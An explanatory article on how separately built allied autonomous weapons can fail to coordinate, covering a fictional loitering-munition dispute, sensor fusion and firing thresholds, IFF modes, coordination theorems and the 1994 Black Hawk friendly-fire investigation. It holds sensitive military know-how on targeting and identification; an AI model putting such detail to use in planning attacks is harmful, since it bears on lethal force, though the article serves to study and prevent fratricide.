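# Coordination failures between separately built AI systems of allied actors

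## Key terms and a worked case of two allied drones that disagree

Coordination failures between allied automated systems occur when friendly forces build machines separately and operate them in the same air, sea or ground space. One machine attacks, collides with or obstructs another without anyone intending harm. Armed forces call a mistaken attack on their own side or an ally fratricide or friendly fire. The problem is much older than artificial intelligence. Radar operators in the Second World War saw only featureless blips and could not tell their own aircraft from the enemy's, and the first radio identification sets date from those years. Now more weapons find, identify and attack targets with little human help, and the organisations that design, train and test them often do not see each other's work.

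Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opened its *Lessons in Learning* (2025) with a fictional case set in eastern Europe in 2035. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres picks up what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A nearby commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they dive onto a target and explode. They come from different manufacturers and are all the commander has. On the approach, one munition's software labels the object an enemy tank, while the other's labels it, with high certainty, a friendly personnel carrier, probably passing through on another operation. Jamming cuts both munitions off from any human, their batteries are running low, the target is about to move, and there is no time to fly back to where a radio works.

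Wallin considers several ways to resolve the disagreement and endorses none of them. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, which may well have the best sensors. Any doubt about the target could cancel the strike. Or each munition could follow its own logic. He adds that the two might fail to agree on a course of action even if they shared their classifications over a working link. A better radio, the obvious remedy, might therefore not solve the problem.

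### Missing facts, contradictory facts and different rules

A better radio would help if the case were slightly different, with one munition's camera showing the vehicle clearly and the other's showing only a shape under branches. One system would then have a fact that the other lacked, and could supply it in a single message.

In the story as Wallin tells it, nothing is missing. Each munition has a label and the labels contradict each other, so exchanging them only brings the contradiction into the open. To resolve it, the systems need to know how far to trust each source, and engineers have a standard way of using that knowledge. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes it in two steps: software first processes each source in a manner specific to its type, then a fusion component combines all the sources and assigns the final identity. In its simplest form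 the combination is a multiplication:

odds after the reports = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is the probability of getting that report if the object is an enemy tank, divided by the probability of getting it if the object is a friendly carrier. In an invented example, the odds start even. The surveillance drone's report is four times as likely for a tank as for a carrier (r₁ = 4), the first munition's is 99 times as likely for a tank (r₂ = 99), and the second munition's is 99 times as likely for a carrier (r₃ = 1/99). The two munitions' reports cancel out, so the surveillance drone, by far the weakest of the three sources, determines the final odds of 4 to 1, which make the probability of an enemy tank 0.8.

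The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to get. Each r has to come from measured error rates, and "high certainty" in one maker's software may not mean the same thing in another's. The multiplication also assumes that the sources err independently. If two makers trained their software on the same pictures, the multiplication counts some of the evidence twice. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), an alliance standard for combining such evidence that a newer edition has since replaced, devotes a chapter to dependencies between sources. The makers would therefore have to share error rates and details of their training data as well as labels.

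Now suppose they have done so, and both munitions put the probability of a tank, p, at 0.8. They can still act differently. Let G be the gain from destroying a tank and L the loss from destroying a friendly carrier. An attack is worth making on average when p × G exceeds (1 − p) × L, or when p is greater than L / (L + G). If one maker set L at three times G and the other set it at nine times G, the first munition attacks above 0.75 and the second only above 0.9. At 0.8 the first attacks and the second keeps circling, though neither has malfunctioned. The result may be worse than if both had followed either rule, because Wallin's commander needed the two munitions together to disable the target. A strike by one munition may leave a tank running, or may still kill the people inside a friendly carrier.

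National rules can produce the same split. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), a commentary by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, argues that a coalition formation may contain systems that would engage a given contact under one country's rules and hold fire under another's. Oktenli infers this from the existence of separate national rules and reports no actual case. But the inference takes few steps, and the split could occur even if every sensor and link worked. Exchanging labels resolves a disagreement caused by a missing fact. Contradictory facts require a shared method of weighing sources, and different rules require an agreement before the mission, such as the behavioural standards Wallin recommends, which set out what a system does near other friendly systems.

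### What the systems must hold alike

The term *common state* covers the facts that systems sharing an environment must hold alike to act safely together. It has four parts.

The two munitions disagree about identity. NATO practice includes the labels "assumed friend" and "suspect" as well as friend, hostile, neutral and unknown, so a label can indicate some doubt.

A position report is of little use without a time stamp. A carrier driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers ten metres every second, so a five-minute-old report of its position may be three kilometres out. Two systems that treat the same old report as current can both be wrong about where the carrier is.

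A unit's intention is where it is going and what it is about to do. Two munitions that agree completely about the tank can still dive at the same moment and collide, or each leave it to the other.

The rules in force determine when a system may attack, when it must ask a human and when it must stop. These rules also change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the US defence secretary to update the department's directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Two weapons from one country may therefore carry different versions of the rules, so rules need a date just as positions do.

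### Identification friend or foe

Militaries have worked longest on identity. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a radio query to an aircraft or vehicle, whose coded reply marks it as friendly. According to *Identification Equipment*, a US Navy training manual, an interrogator transmits the query on 1,030 MHz, a transponder on the other craft replies on 1,090 MHz, and the reply appears as a symbol on the radar screen. There are several modes of query.

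| Mode | What the reply carries | Codes available | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General identification or mission | 32 | No |
| 2 | The individual aircraft or ship | 4,096 | No |
| 3/A | Air traffic control code, shared with civil aviation | 4,096 | No |
| C | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet | 1,278 | No |
| 4 | Friendly status only | Set by a secret key | Yes |
| 5 | Friendly status, with position as an option | Set by a secret key | Yes |

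Replies in Modes 1, 2, 3/A and C look alike on the air, so the interrogator can interpret a reply only by recording which question it just sent.

Mode 1 is weak proof that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy who learns one of its 32 codes can send it. But allies can use it without sharing secret equipment. All the coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used it, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's account of how a US Patriot missile battery shot down an RAF aircraft. Mode 4 uses cryptography to prevent such imitation. The question carries up to 32 pulses of information, and the transponder needs the right key to compute the three-pulse reply from them.

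Mode 5 replaces Mode 4. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to foreign governments, set the changeover for 2020 in its policy memorandum *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2018). Mode 5 adds a stronger cipher and time-dependent authentication. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last query before a weapon fires, which the target's transponder answers even when on standby.

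The agency's memorandum defines IFF (identification friend or foe) as a means of telling whether a craft is "friendly or unknown", but the Navy manual has operators class a craft that does not answer as "unknown" or "hostile". The memorandum is right about what the radio can establish, because a transponder may have lost power or hold the wrong key, and many civilian aircraft carry no military transponder. To class a silent craft as "hostile", a crew or a computer must add another rule, about speed, height or flight path, and separately built systems may add different ones.

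A shared written standard does not guarantee that the sets built to it will work together. The US services and some NATO countries each developed their own Mode 5 equipment. In 2006, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), warned that with so many programmes and vendors, some sets might not interoperate and might fail to prevent fratricide. The hardware in the Navy's own trial met neither NATO nor US standards. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* reported much better results from a two-week joint test seven years later, in which US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties off the American east coast. Sets on fighters, helicopters and patrol aircraft from all four services worked together. But Patriot and Aegis, the Army's and the Navy's main air defence systems, both needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation,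 the feature meant to stop them from shooting down a friend. Aegis could not come online at the start because the published procedure for starting its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong.

### From single replies to a shared picture

An IFF query checks whether one craft is friendly at one moment. In blue-force tracking, friendly units report their own positions without being queried, and the system shows them on a shared map. A unit without a working tracking device does not appear, so an empty area of the map does not prove that no friendly units are there, just as a silent transponder does not prove that a craft is hostile.

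An air picture is the set of tracked aircraft and missiles, with their labels, that a command post or weapon crew sees. Crews fill it largely through data links, which the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN 13-116* (2020) calls the primary means of exchanging tactical information between units. According to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a contractor's guide, these links carry radar and sonar tracks, IFF replies, electronic warfare data, units' reports of their own positions, and visual sightings. The main Western link, Link 16, divides each second into 128 time slots and allots them among participants.

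Each post has its own air picture, made up of the data that reached it. In the 2013 test, DOT&E found that some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, because the services' software did not all use the same edition of the message standard. One post could therefore have an aircraft marked as a confirmed friend while another on the same network had a track for it without that confirmation. The second post would be missing a fact.

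Deconfliction keeps friendly systems out of each other's way by dividing space, time, height or tasks between them, which reduces their need for shared facts. In 2003, for example, aircraft returning to base in Kuwait had fixed speeds and heights. Wallin's commander could have ruled out a collision or half a strike by giving the target to one munition and keeping the other at a distance. But this would not have made the label more accurate, and whether a friendly crew was attacked would have depended on which munition the commander chose.

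Releasability is the rule attached to a piece of classified information that determines which allies may receive it, and governments control secret equipment in much the same way. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's rules, a foreign government can get Mode 4 and 5 sets only through the US process for releasing communications security material, and the National Security Agency must approve the sale of the cipher devices. A general approval usually suffices for aircraft made in the United States. An ally needs a specific approval to fit US-made sets to its own aircraft or one from a third country, so separately built platforms face the heavier procedure. The buyer must also request the keys from a US office, and without them an aircraft with the right set installed cannot reply to an interrogation.

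### Who counts as an ally

Coalition states are an obvious example of allied actors. An article in Foreign Policy (2025) defines interoperability as the ability to conduct military operations together. It warns that this was difficult even before the recent boom in machine learning, and that each country is now racing to build its own AI arsenal. To be interoperable, separately built systems need compatible behaviour as well as compatible messages. Global Security Review reports that in February 2026, more than 200 personnel from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous capabilities together off Australia's east coast.

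The services of a single state can build systems that are just as incompatible. During the Second World War, each American service developed its own IFF equipment, with little or no interchangeability, and they did not pool their requirements until 1963. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) describes much the same pattern in autonomy today, with each service using its own frameworks and international partners bringing further standards. Yamada and Schaefer both work for companies that sell such systems, and they acknowledge a commercial interest, but the history of Mode 5 supports them on this point.

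Contractors also belong on the list. In Wallin's story, the important division is between two manufacturers whose munitions serve the same commander. A company may guard its training data and error rates as closely as a government guards its ciphers, so munitions from different companies may have little information about each other even when they serve the same country.

### Automated weapons and learned AI

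Wallin's case is fictional, and most investigations of real friendly fire concern either older automated weapons or no automation at all. Human crews took part in nearly all of those incidents. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that states have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades, including Patriot, Aegis, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-type loitering munitions. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* attributes the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Such cases are direct evidence about automated weapons, but they are evidence only by analogy about learned AI, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

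Parts of the analogy look sound. Allies can design their systems separately however the software works, and CNAS applies its warnings to groups of autonomous systems whether or not they use AI. Partial information and the shortage of time carry over too. Jamming and missing keys affect both trained and hand-written classifiers. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, and a munition on a failing battery may have less.

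Other parts are doubtful. Human crews can improvise by calling a neighbouring unit or holding fire because something looks odd. In announcing Wallin's report, CNAS (2025) argued that autonomous systems cannot rely on such informal coordination and that their makers must program coordination in beforehand. *Insights for the Third Offset*, from the US research organisation CNA, likewise predicts that interoperability will be harder for autonomous systems than for earlier ones. If they are right, the old record understates the danger. The difference from human crews is smaller for agents built on language models, which can exchange free text and could at least ask a partner what its label is based on, provided the link survives.

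A trained image classifier is also harder to inspect than the Patriot computer. British investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria for recognising a hostile missile, and they concluded that the criteria were too broad. A trained classifier contains no such list of criteria, so an ally can test it on examples but cannot predict by inspection where its labels will differ from those of another maker's system.

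## Theory of joint action without shared information, 1976 to 2002

Between 1976 and 2002, economists and computer scientists worked out how well two decision-makers can act together when each has only part of the relevant information. Their theorems are about ideal reasoners, so they apply to older automated weapons and learned AI only as far as those systems fit the assumptions. Judging how much these limits on coordination matter in practice requires the accident record and tests of trained agents.

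### The coordinated attack problem

In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray posed a problem in which two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. If they attack together they win, but if one attacks alone it loses. One general wants to propose an attack at dawn, but the generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on the way. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

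Suppose the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A cannot safely attack. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, and he gets through again. A now knows that B received the plan, but B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A cannot tell whether that message arrived.

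*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) sets out a proof that no number of messages is enough. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. If none arrive, B has not heard of the plan and there can be no joint attack. Assume that k messages are not enough, and suppose that some protocol succeeds with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The protocol guarantees that if one general attacks, both do, so the recipient must attack even if the last message goes missing. The joint attack therefore happens with only k messages, which contradicts the assumption. It follows that neither general ever attacks under a protocol that never leaves one attacking alone.

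What the generals lack is common knowledge. In Halpern and Moses's main definition, a system knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with the information the system has. That fits a missile computer without crediting it with awareness. If E(x) means that everyone in the group knows x, then x is common knowledge when the whole of this series is true:

E(x), E(E(x)), E(E(E(x))), and so on without end

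Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other side knows, but a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses also prove more generally that when any message can fail to arrive, communication cannot create common knowledge that would not have arisen without it.

The proof rules out a guarantee that the generals will attack together, but Halpern and Moses point out that a protocol can provide a high probability of it if the generals will accept that. This seems a sensible standard for weapons, since their sensors are also uncertain. But even when messages almost always arrive, attacking may still be a bad choice for each general.

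### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them learns which of two possible situations they are in. The version here applies his structure to the generals' story, takes its probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, and uses invented payoffs.

Conditions favour an attack with probability 0.49, and only General A finds out whether they do. If they do, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 0.01 probability of being lost. Each general sees only how many messages his own computer has sent and received. A general who holds gets 0. If both attack in good conditions, each gets 1. A general who attacks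 alone or in bad conditions loses 2.

A holds in bad conditions. If B's computer has received nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or they are good and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Bad conditions are about a hundred times as likely, so B holds too.

Now suppose conditions are good and A has received no confirmation. Either A's message got lost (0.01), or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that B received nothing is therefore 0.01 / 0.0199, or 0.5025, and in that case B holds. Even if B would certainly attack in the other case, attacking would earn A on average

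0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51

so A holds. B, having received one message and sent a confirmation that brought no reply, faces the same sum about A and holds as well. The argument repeats at every length. An average exchange runs to about a hundred messages, and at the end of it both generals hold.

Switching off the confirmations solves the problem. If A sends one message and attacks whenever conditions are good, and B attacks on receiving it, A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. B knows that A is attacking, and neither general would do better by holding. Confirmations do harm because one is always lost eventually, and a cautious general who doesn't receive it has a reason to hold.

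Rubinstein's result also holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players, according to *Faulty Communication*, a later article on variations of the game. But it depends on both sides reasoning through the whole chain. If two machines instead followed a fixed rule to attack after receiving any message, then in good conditions both would attack 98 per cent of the time, and one would attack alone 1 per cent of the time. Their makers would have to agree on that rule beforehand.

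### The agreement theorem and the common prior

In both problems so far, one side has a fact and must pass it on. But the two munitions, one labeling a vehicle an enemy tank and the other labeling it a friendly carrier, could exchange labels perfectly and still disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave conditions under which such a disagreement cannot last. Suppose two people start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before either received private information. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

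In the proof, let P be the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides P into separate cells. Since it is common knowledge that this person's probability for the event is q₁, it is q₁ in every cell and therefore in P as a whole. The same argument for the second person gives q₂ for P as a whole. If they share a prior, the event has only one probability in P, so q₁ = q₂. This last step fails if their priors differ, because the event can then have two probabilities in P.

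Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, their probabilities are one half and one third, and they still differ because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the second's figure.

His main illustration is a coin of unknown bias. Both people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who saw tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The figures are harder to interpret if each person may have seen several tosses, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. Repeated exchanges of revised figures will still lead them to the same probability, but only if they began with the same view of how many tosses each was likely to see.

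Later work made the theorem more practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) summarises proofs that a finite number of exchanges is enough for agreement when the number of possible situations is finite, and that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement does not grow with the complexity of the problem. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) bounds how far two probabilities can differ when they are only nearly common knowledge. Its results cover noisy communication, so an imperfect link need not prevent agreement. All of these results assume a common prior.

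Separately trained classifiers may not have a common prior. A classifier's closest equivalent to a prior comes from its training data, including how often each kind of object appears there. Suppose two makers' software extracts the same evidence from a picture, and both treat it as four times as likely for a tank as for a carrier. If half the vehicles in the first maker's data were tanks, its software puts the probability of a tank at 0.8. If only one in ten was a tank in the second maker's data, its software puts the probability at 0.31. Repeatedly exchanging these figures gives neither system a reason to change its own, because both already have the same evidence from the picture.

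One could object that training data is itself information, so the makers did start from the same ignorance. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi for the view that only differences in information can justify different probabilities. On that view the theorem does apply, but each munition would have to compute what its partner's label implies about the partner's training set, allowing for every set the partner might have had, and an ordinary image classifier contains no model for doing this.

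Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how two such models could be made to agree. Models can be equally accurate overall and still differ on many individual cases. If their owners agree on the data, or on how to sample it, they can find a large group of cases where the models' average predictions clearly differ, then check how often the outcome occurred. At least one model must be wrong about that group, and correcting it reduces its error. After a limited number of such corrections, the two models agree on almost every case.

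Allies could run this procedure before a mission if they had a shared set of labelled pictures, but two munitions could not run it over a target, because nobody has yet identified the vehicle. For the few cases that remain in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest extra time or a panel of experts, but a jammed munition has neither.

### Planning for agents that see different things

The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models actions directly and does not require anyone to agree on a probability. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) defined it for a team of m agents with the following elements.

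| Symbol | Meaning | Example with two munitions |
|---|---|---|
| S, s₀ | The possible states of the world, and the starting state | What the vehicle is, where everyone is, how much battery is left |
| Aⁱ | The actions open to agent i | Dive, or keep circling |
| P(s′ \| s, a¹, …, aᵐ) | The probability of moving from state s to s′ when the agents take actions a¹ to aᵐ | How likely two dives are to disable the tank |
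| R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) | The reward that the whole team shares | A gain for a tank, a large loss for a carrier |
| Ωⁱ | The observations agent i can receive | Readings from its own camera |
| O(o¹, …, oᵐ \| a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) | The probability that the agents receive observations o¹ to oᵐ | How often each camera misreads a carrier |
| T | The number of time steps | How long the batteries last |

A local policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations one agent might receive, and cannot depend on what the other agents observe. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least a given number K.

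An algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time when a single agent can see the state, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the problem's size. If the agent has only partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that two agents are enough for this hardness even when their combined observations would reveal the whole state.

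If an agent receives one of two possible observations at each of five steps, it can have any of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 observation histories. With two actions to choose from, it has 2⁶² possible policies, and two such agents have 2¹²⁴ pairs of policies, about 2 × 10³⁷. A lone agent can reduce the work of finding a good policy by keeping a running probability for each state, but this is not enough for a member of a team, because its best action also depends on what the others have seen and will therefore do.

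The result applies to finding exact solutions in the worst case, so small or well-structured problems can still be easy. It also assumes that a single planner writes every agent's policy. Allies who build their systems separately have no such planner, so each has to choose a policy while guessing at the other's.

The extra difficulty disappears when agents can communicate instantly and without penalty. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), Pynadath and Tambe proved that a team can then do no better than to have its members send each other everything they observe. All the agents then have the same history, so a single imaginary decision-maker could choose all their actions. The team's problem becomes the one-agent problem with partial observations, which is PSPACE-complete. This problem is still hard because the sensors are noisy. The agents must also interpret messages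 the same way and follow the same joint policy, and a radio link ensures neither.

### A worked example: fire or hold

An invented example that can be solved by hand shows how much sharing information can help. An object is equally likely to be an enemy tank or a friendly carrier. Two systems each get one private reading, which is right with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. Each system then decides once whether to fire or hold. Both must fire to destroy a tank. The team loses 6 points if a tank survives and 10 if at least one system fires at a carrier.

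Without sharing, each system has four policies: always fire, always hold, fire on an enemy reading, or fire on a friendly reading. The best of the 16 pairs is for both to fire on an enemy reading. Both read a tank correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a tank survives with probability 0.36. At least one system misreads a carrier, and fires at it, with probability 0.36 as well. The expected loss is

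½ × 0.36 × 6 + ½ × 0.36 × 10 = 2.88

If the systems share their readings, the best policy is to fire when both readings are "enemy" and otherwise to hold. A tank survives as often as before, but a carrier comes under fire only if both readings are wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected loss falls to

½ × 0.36 × 6 + ½ × 0.04 × 10 = 1.28

The whole gain from sharing comes from firing less often on friends.

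| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Both see both readings and fire only if both are "enemy" | 1.28 |
| One sends its reading and both act on it | 1.60 |
| Each fires on its own "enemy" reading | 2.88 |
| Both always hold | 3.00 |
| One fires on its own "enemy" reading, the other always holds | 4.00 |

A single one-way message brings most of the benefit. But the receiving system must then ignore its own sensor and sometimes fire at a target the sensor identifies as friendly, which an ally may refuse to allow.

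The loss of 4.00 can arise when the two makers choose their rules without consulting each other. Firing on an enemy reading is reasonable if the partner does the same, and always holding is reasonable if the partner may not fire. But if one system fires on an enemy reading while the other always holds, every tank survives and a carrier still comes under fire a fifth of the time.

### Weaker conditions than common knowledge

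Practical systems routinely coordinate without common knowledge, because few tasks need a guarantee of simultaneous action. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced certainty with a probability of at least p. In lecture notes on their work, Oyama (2015) calls an event p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it occurs. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p.

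Common p-belief allows joint action at a risk that each side accepts. In the generals' game, attacking is worthwhile if the other general attacks with a probability above 2/3. A single message sent without confirmation is enough if it arrives, because A is 99% sure that it arrived and B is certain. A long exchange of confirmations is not enough, because each general believes with probability 0.5025 that the other is one message behind. If the loss from attacking alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 1/3, and the generals could attack even with confirmations. Weapons will seldom have so low a threshold when a mistake can kill a friendly crew.

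Another way to relax the requirement is to allow some delay. If a message without a timestamp arrives either instantly or after one second, it never becomes common knowledge, because each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second. But both sides learn the message within a second of each other, and Halpern and Moses show that this is enough for actions that only need to happen within a fixed time of one another. For two drones flying at 50 metres a second, a one-second window means 50 metres of uncertainty in position, which they can allow for by flying farther apart. If the message is timestamped and the clocks agree exactly, it becomes common knowledge once the longest possible delay has passed.

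Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, redefine common knowledge so that it does not have to arise at the same instant for everyone. In their example, a general sends news around noon by an emissary who is certain to arrive, but may take one or two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare for an attack at sundown. The first can start preparing when he sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives, and they will attack together without accurate clocks. Gonczarowski and Moses do not extend this to the electronic mail game, where a message may never arrive. If messages can fail altogether, as they can under jamming, no protocol that ever leads to an attack can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other will attack too, even at a later time.

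A rule that is safe under any belief does not depend on messages. A system that always holds will never hit a carrier, whatever it misreads and whatever its partner believes. In the worked example, two such systems have an expected loss of 3.00, all of it from surviving tanks, compared with 1.28 for two that share their readings. Deconfliction by space or time can result in a smaller loss than always holding.

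Deconfliction requires agreement in advance, which Halpern and Moses's theorem allows. Facts that every system has from the start can be common knowledge without any messages, and systems with a shared clock have common knowledge of the time. Two allied drones can both follow a rule to stay out of a valley until five o'clock, even under complete jamming, provided that their makers agreed on the rule and each maker knows that the other installed it.

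## Coalition friendly fire investigations, 1994 to 2002

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died, including British, French and Turkish officers. Eight years later, a US F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers on a firing range in Afghanistan, killing four. People made every decision to fire, so the cases are only an analogy for learned AI systems. But investigators established in detail who knew what before each attack. Their findings make it possible to test whether missing information caused the deaths, or whether the crews broke rules or acted too soon on the information they had.

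### Who knew where the Black Hawks were

The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Kurds and keep Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. An air component planned the fighters' missions, while a separate coordination centre sent the Army's helicopters to Kurdish villages. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, circled over Turkey. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a General Accounting Office review for Congress, the AWACS crew had to identify unknown aircraft and warn friendly ones of threats.

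*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, sets out the sequence of events. The Black Hawks reported to the AWACS as they entered Iraq, landed at the town of Zakhu, and half an hour later reported leaving for Irbil, deep in the no-fly zone. According to timings that The Virginian-Pilot took from the investigators' chronology, they entered mountainous terrain and disappeared from the AWACS radar 17 minutes after leaving Zakhu. The F-15s entered the zone nine minutes later, and within two more minutes the lead pilot's radar detected something flying low and slowly. He told the AWACS, and a controller answered that there was no radar contact there. When he called again, a controller confirmed radar returns there, but nobody mentioned friendly helicopters. Each F-15 made one pass to look, and the lead pilot announced that he saw Hinds, a Russian-made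 helicopter that Iraq flew. Each pilot then fired one missile.

The F-15 pilots had no flight times for the Black Hawks. GAO found that the daily Air Tasking Order, which gave aircraft their flight times and IFF codes, listed the helicopters only "as required" because their schedules changed so often. The Army sent daily updates, but they came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air component. The head of an F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopters' flight details on his own initiative, since his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15 squadron flew no low-altitude missions and had not asked for the details. The task force commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter schedules at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

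Normally no coalition aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had searched it, but the Black Hawks had permission to go in early. The F-15 pilots also did not know about this exception, so any aircraft already in the zone would have looked like an intruder to them.

Only the AWACS crew had most of the facts, and these were divided among its members. The controller for aircraft travelling to and from the zone had heard the helicopter crews report that they were going to "Lima", but he did not know that this meant Irbil and thought they were still near the border. By custom he also kept control of helicopters inside the zone, so he had not handed them over to the colleague who controlled the fighters there.

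When mountains hid the Black Hawks, the AWACS computer kept moving their track at its last speed and heading, but the letter H that marked it as a helicopter disappeared. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the loose symbol. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. At his court-martial, the senior director explained that a data link relayed the display to commanders on the ground, and that the crew did not want to send them a wrong position. But dropping the symbol also removed the information that friendly helicopters had recently been there. A label such as "friendly helicopters, last seen nine minutes ago" would have been accurate when the F-15s entered, and might have prevented the shootdown.

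The AWACS crew had another chance to notice the helicopters about seven minutes before the shoot-down, when the aircraft began to receive their IFF replies again. The replies came intermittently, then continuously for two minutes, until the fighters were so close to the helicopters that their symbols ran together. The president of the Air Force's investigation board found no evidence that the controllers noticed these replies.

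| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk crews | Their own route and position | The radio traffic between the F-15s and the AWACS |
| Controller for traffic to and from the zone | The helicopters' report of leaving for "Lima" | Their true position |
| Controller for the zone | The F-15s' reports of unknown contacts | A handover of the helicopters |
| F-15 pilots | Radar contacts, IFF results and a few seconds' view | The helicopters' schedule and their permission to enter early |
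| Task force commander | The helicopter schedules given to the F-16s | The fact that the F-15s did not receive them |

### Radios and identification codes

The Black Hawks stayed on the radio frequency for the journey to the zone, while the F-15s used the frequency for the zone. Sharing a frequency would not have been enough for them to talk, because the fighters' radios used an anti-jamming mode that the Army helicopters' radios lacked. F-15 pilots had orders to switch this mode off when talking to certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. Nobody had checked the helicopters' separate frequency against the fighters' procedures. According to Leveson and colleagues, the commander testified that he understood that the helicopters used a separate frequency for safety, because they lacked the newer radios.

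The Black Hawks' IFF transponders used three modes in the zone.

| Mode | What the helicopters sent | What the F-15 pilots did | What they reported seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42, the code for outside the zone | Looked for 52, the code for inside | No friendly reply |
| 2 | The correct code for each aircraft | Left this mode out of their briefing | No friendly reply |
| 4 | An encrypted reply, if the sets were working and held the right key | Lead pilot queried three times, wingman once | A momentary friendly reply to the lead pilot's first query, then nothing |

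The Army crews' use of the wrong Mode 1 code was an established habit. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept using the code for outside the zone while inside it, and that nobody had told them to change it. The fighter pilots also departed from the written order, which made Modes 2 and 4 the main means of identification, because the lead pilot had briefed Modes 1 and 4.

The board president attributed the missing Mode 1 reply to a wrong code. A later Air Force task force showed that this could not be the full explanation, because the lead pilot said he had made two of his queries with settings that should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving both modes from the helicopters at about that time. Leveson and colleagues say the board president's error and its correction concerned Mode 4, but GAO's account makes clear that they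 concerned Modes 1 and 2. Nobody has explained why Mode 4 failed. The board president listed several possible causes, including wrong settings, wrongly loaded codes, hills in the way, and two helicopters close together garbling each other's replies.

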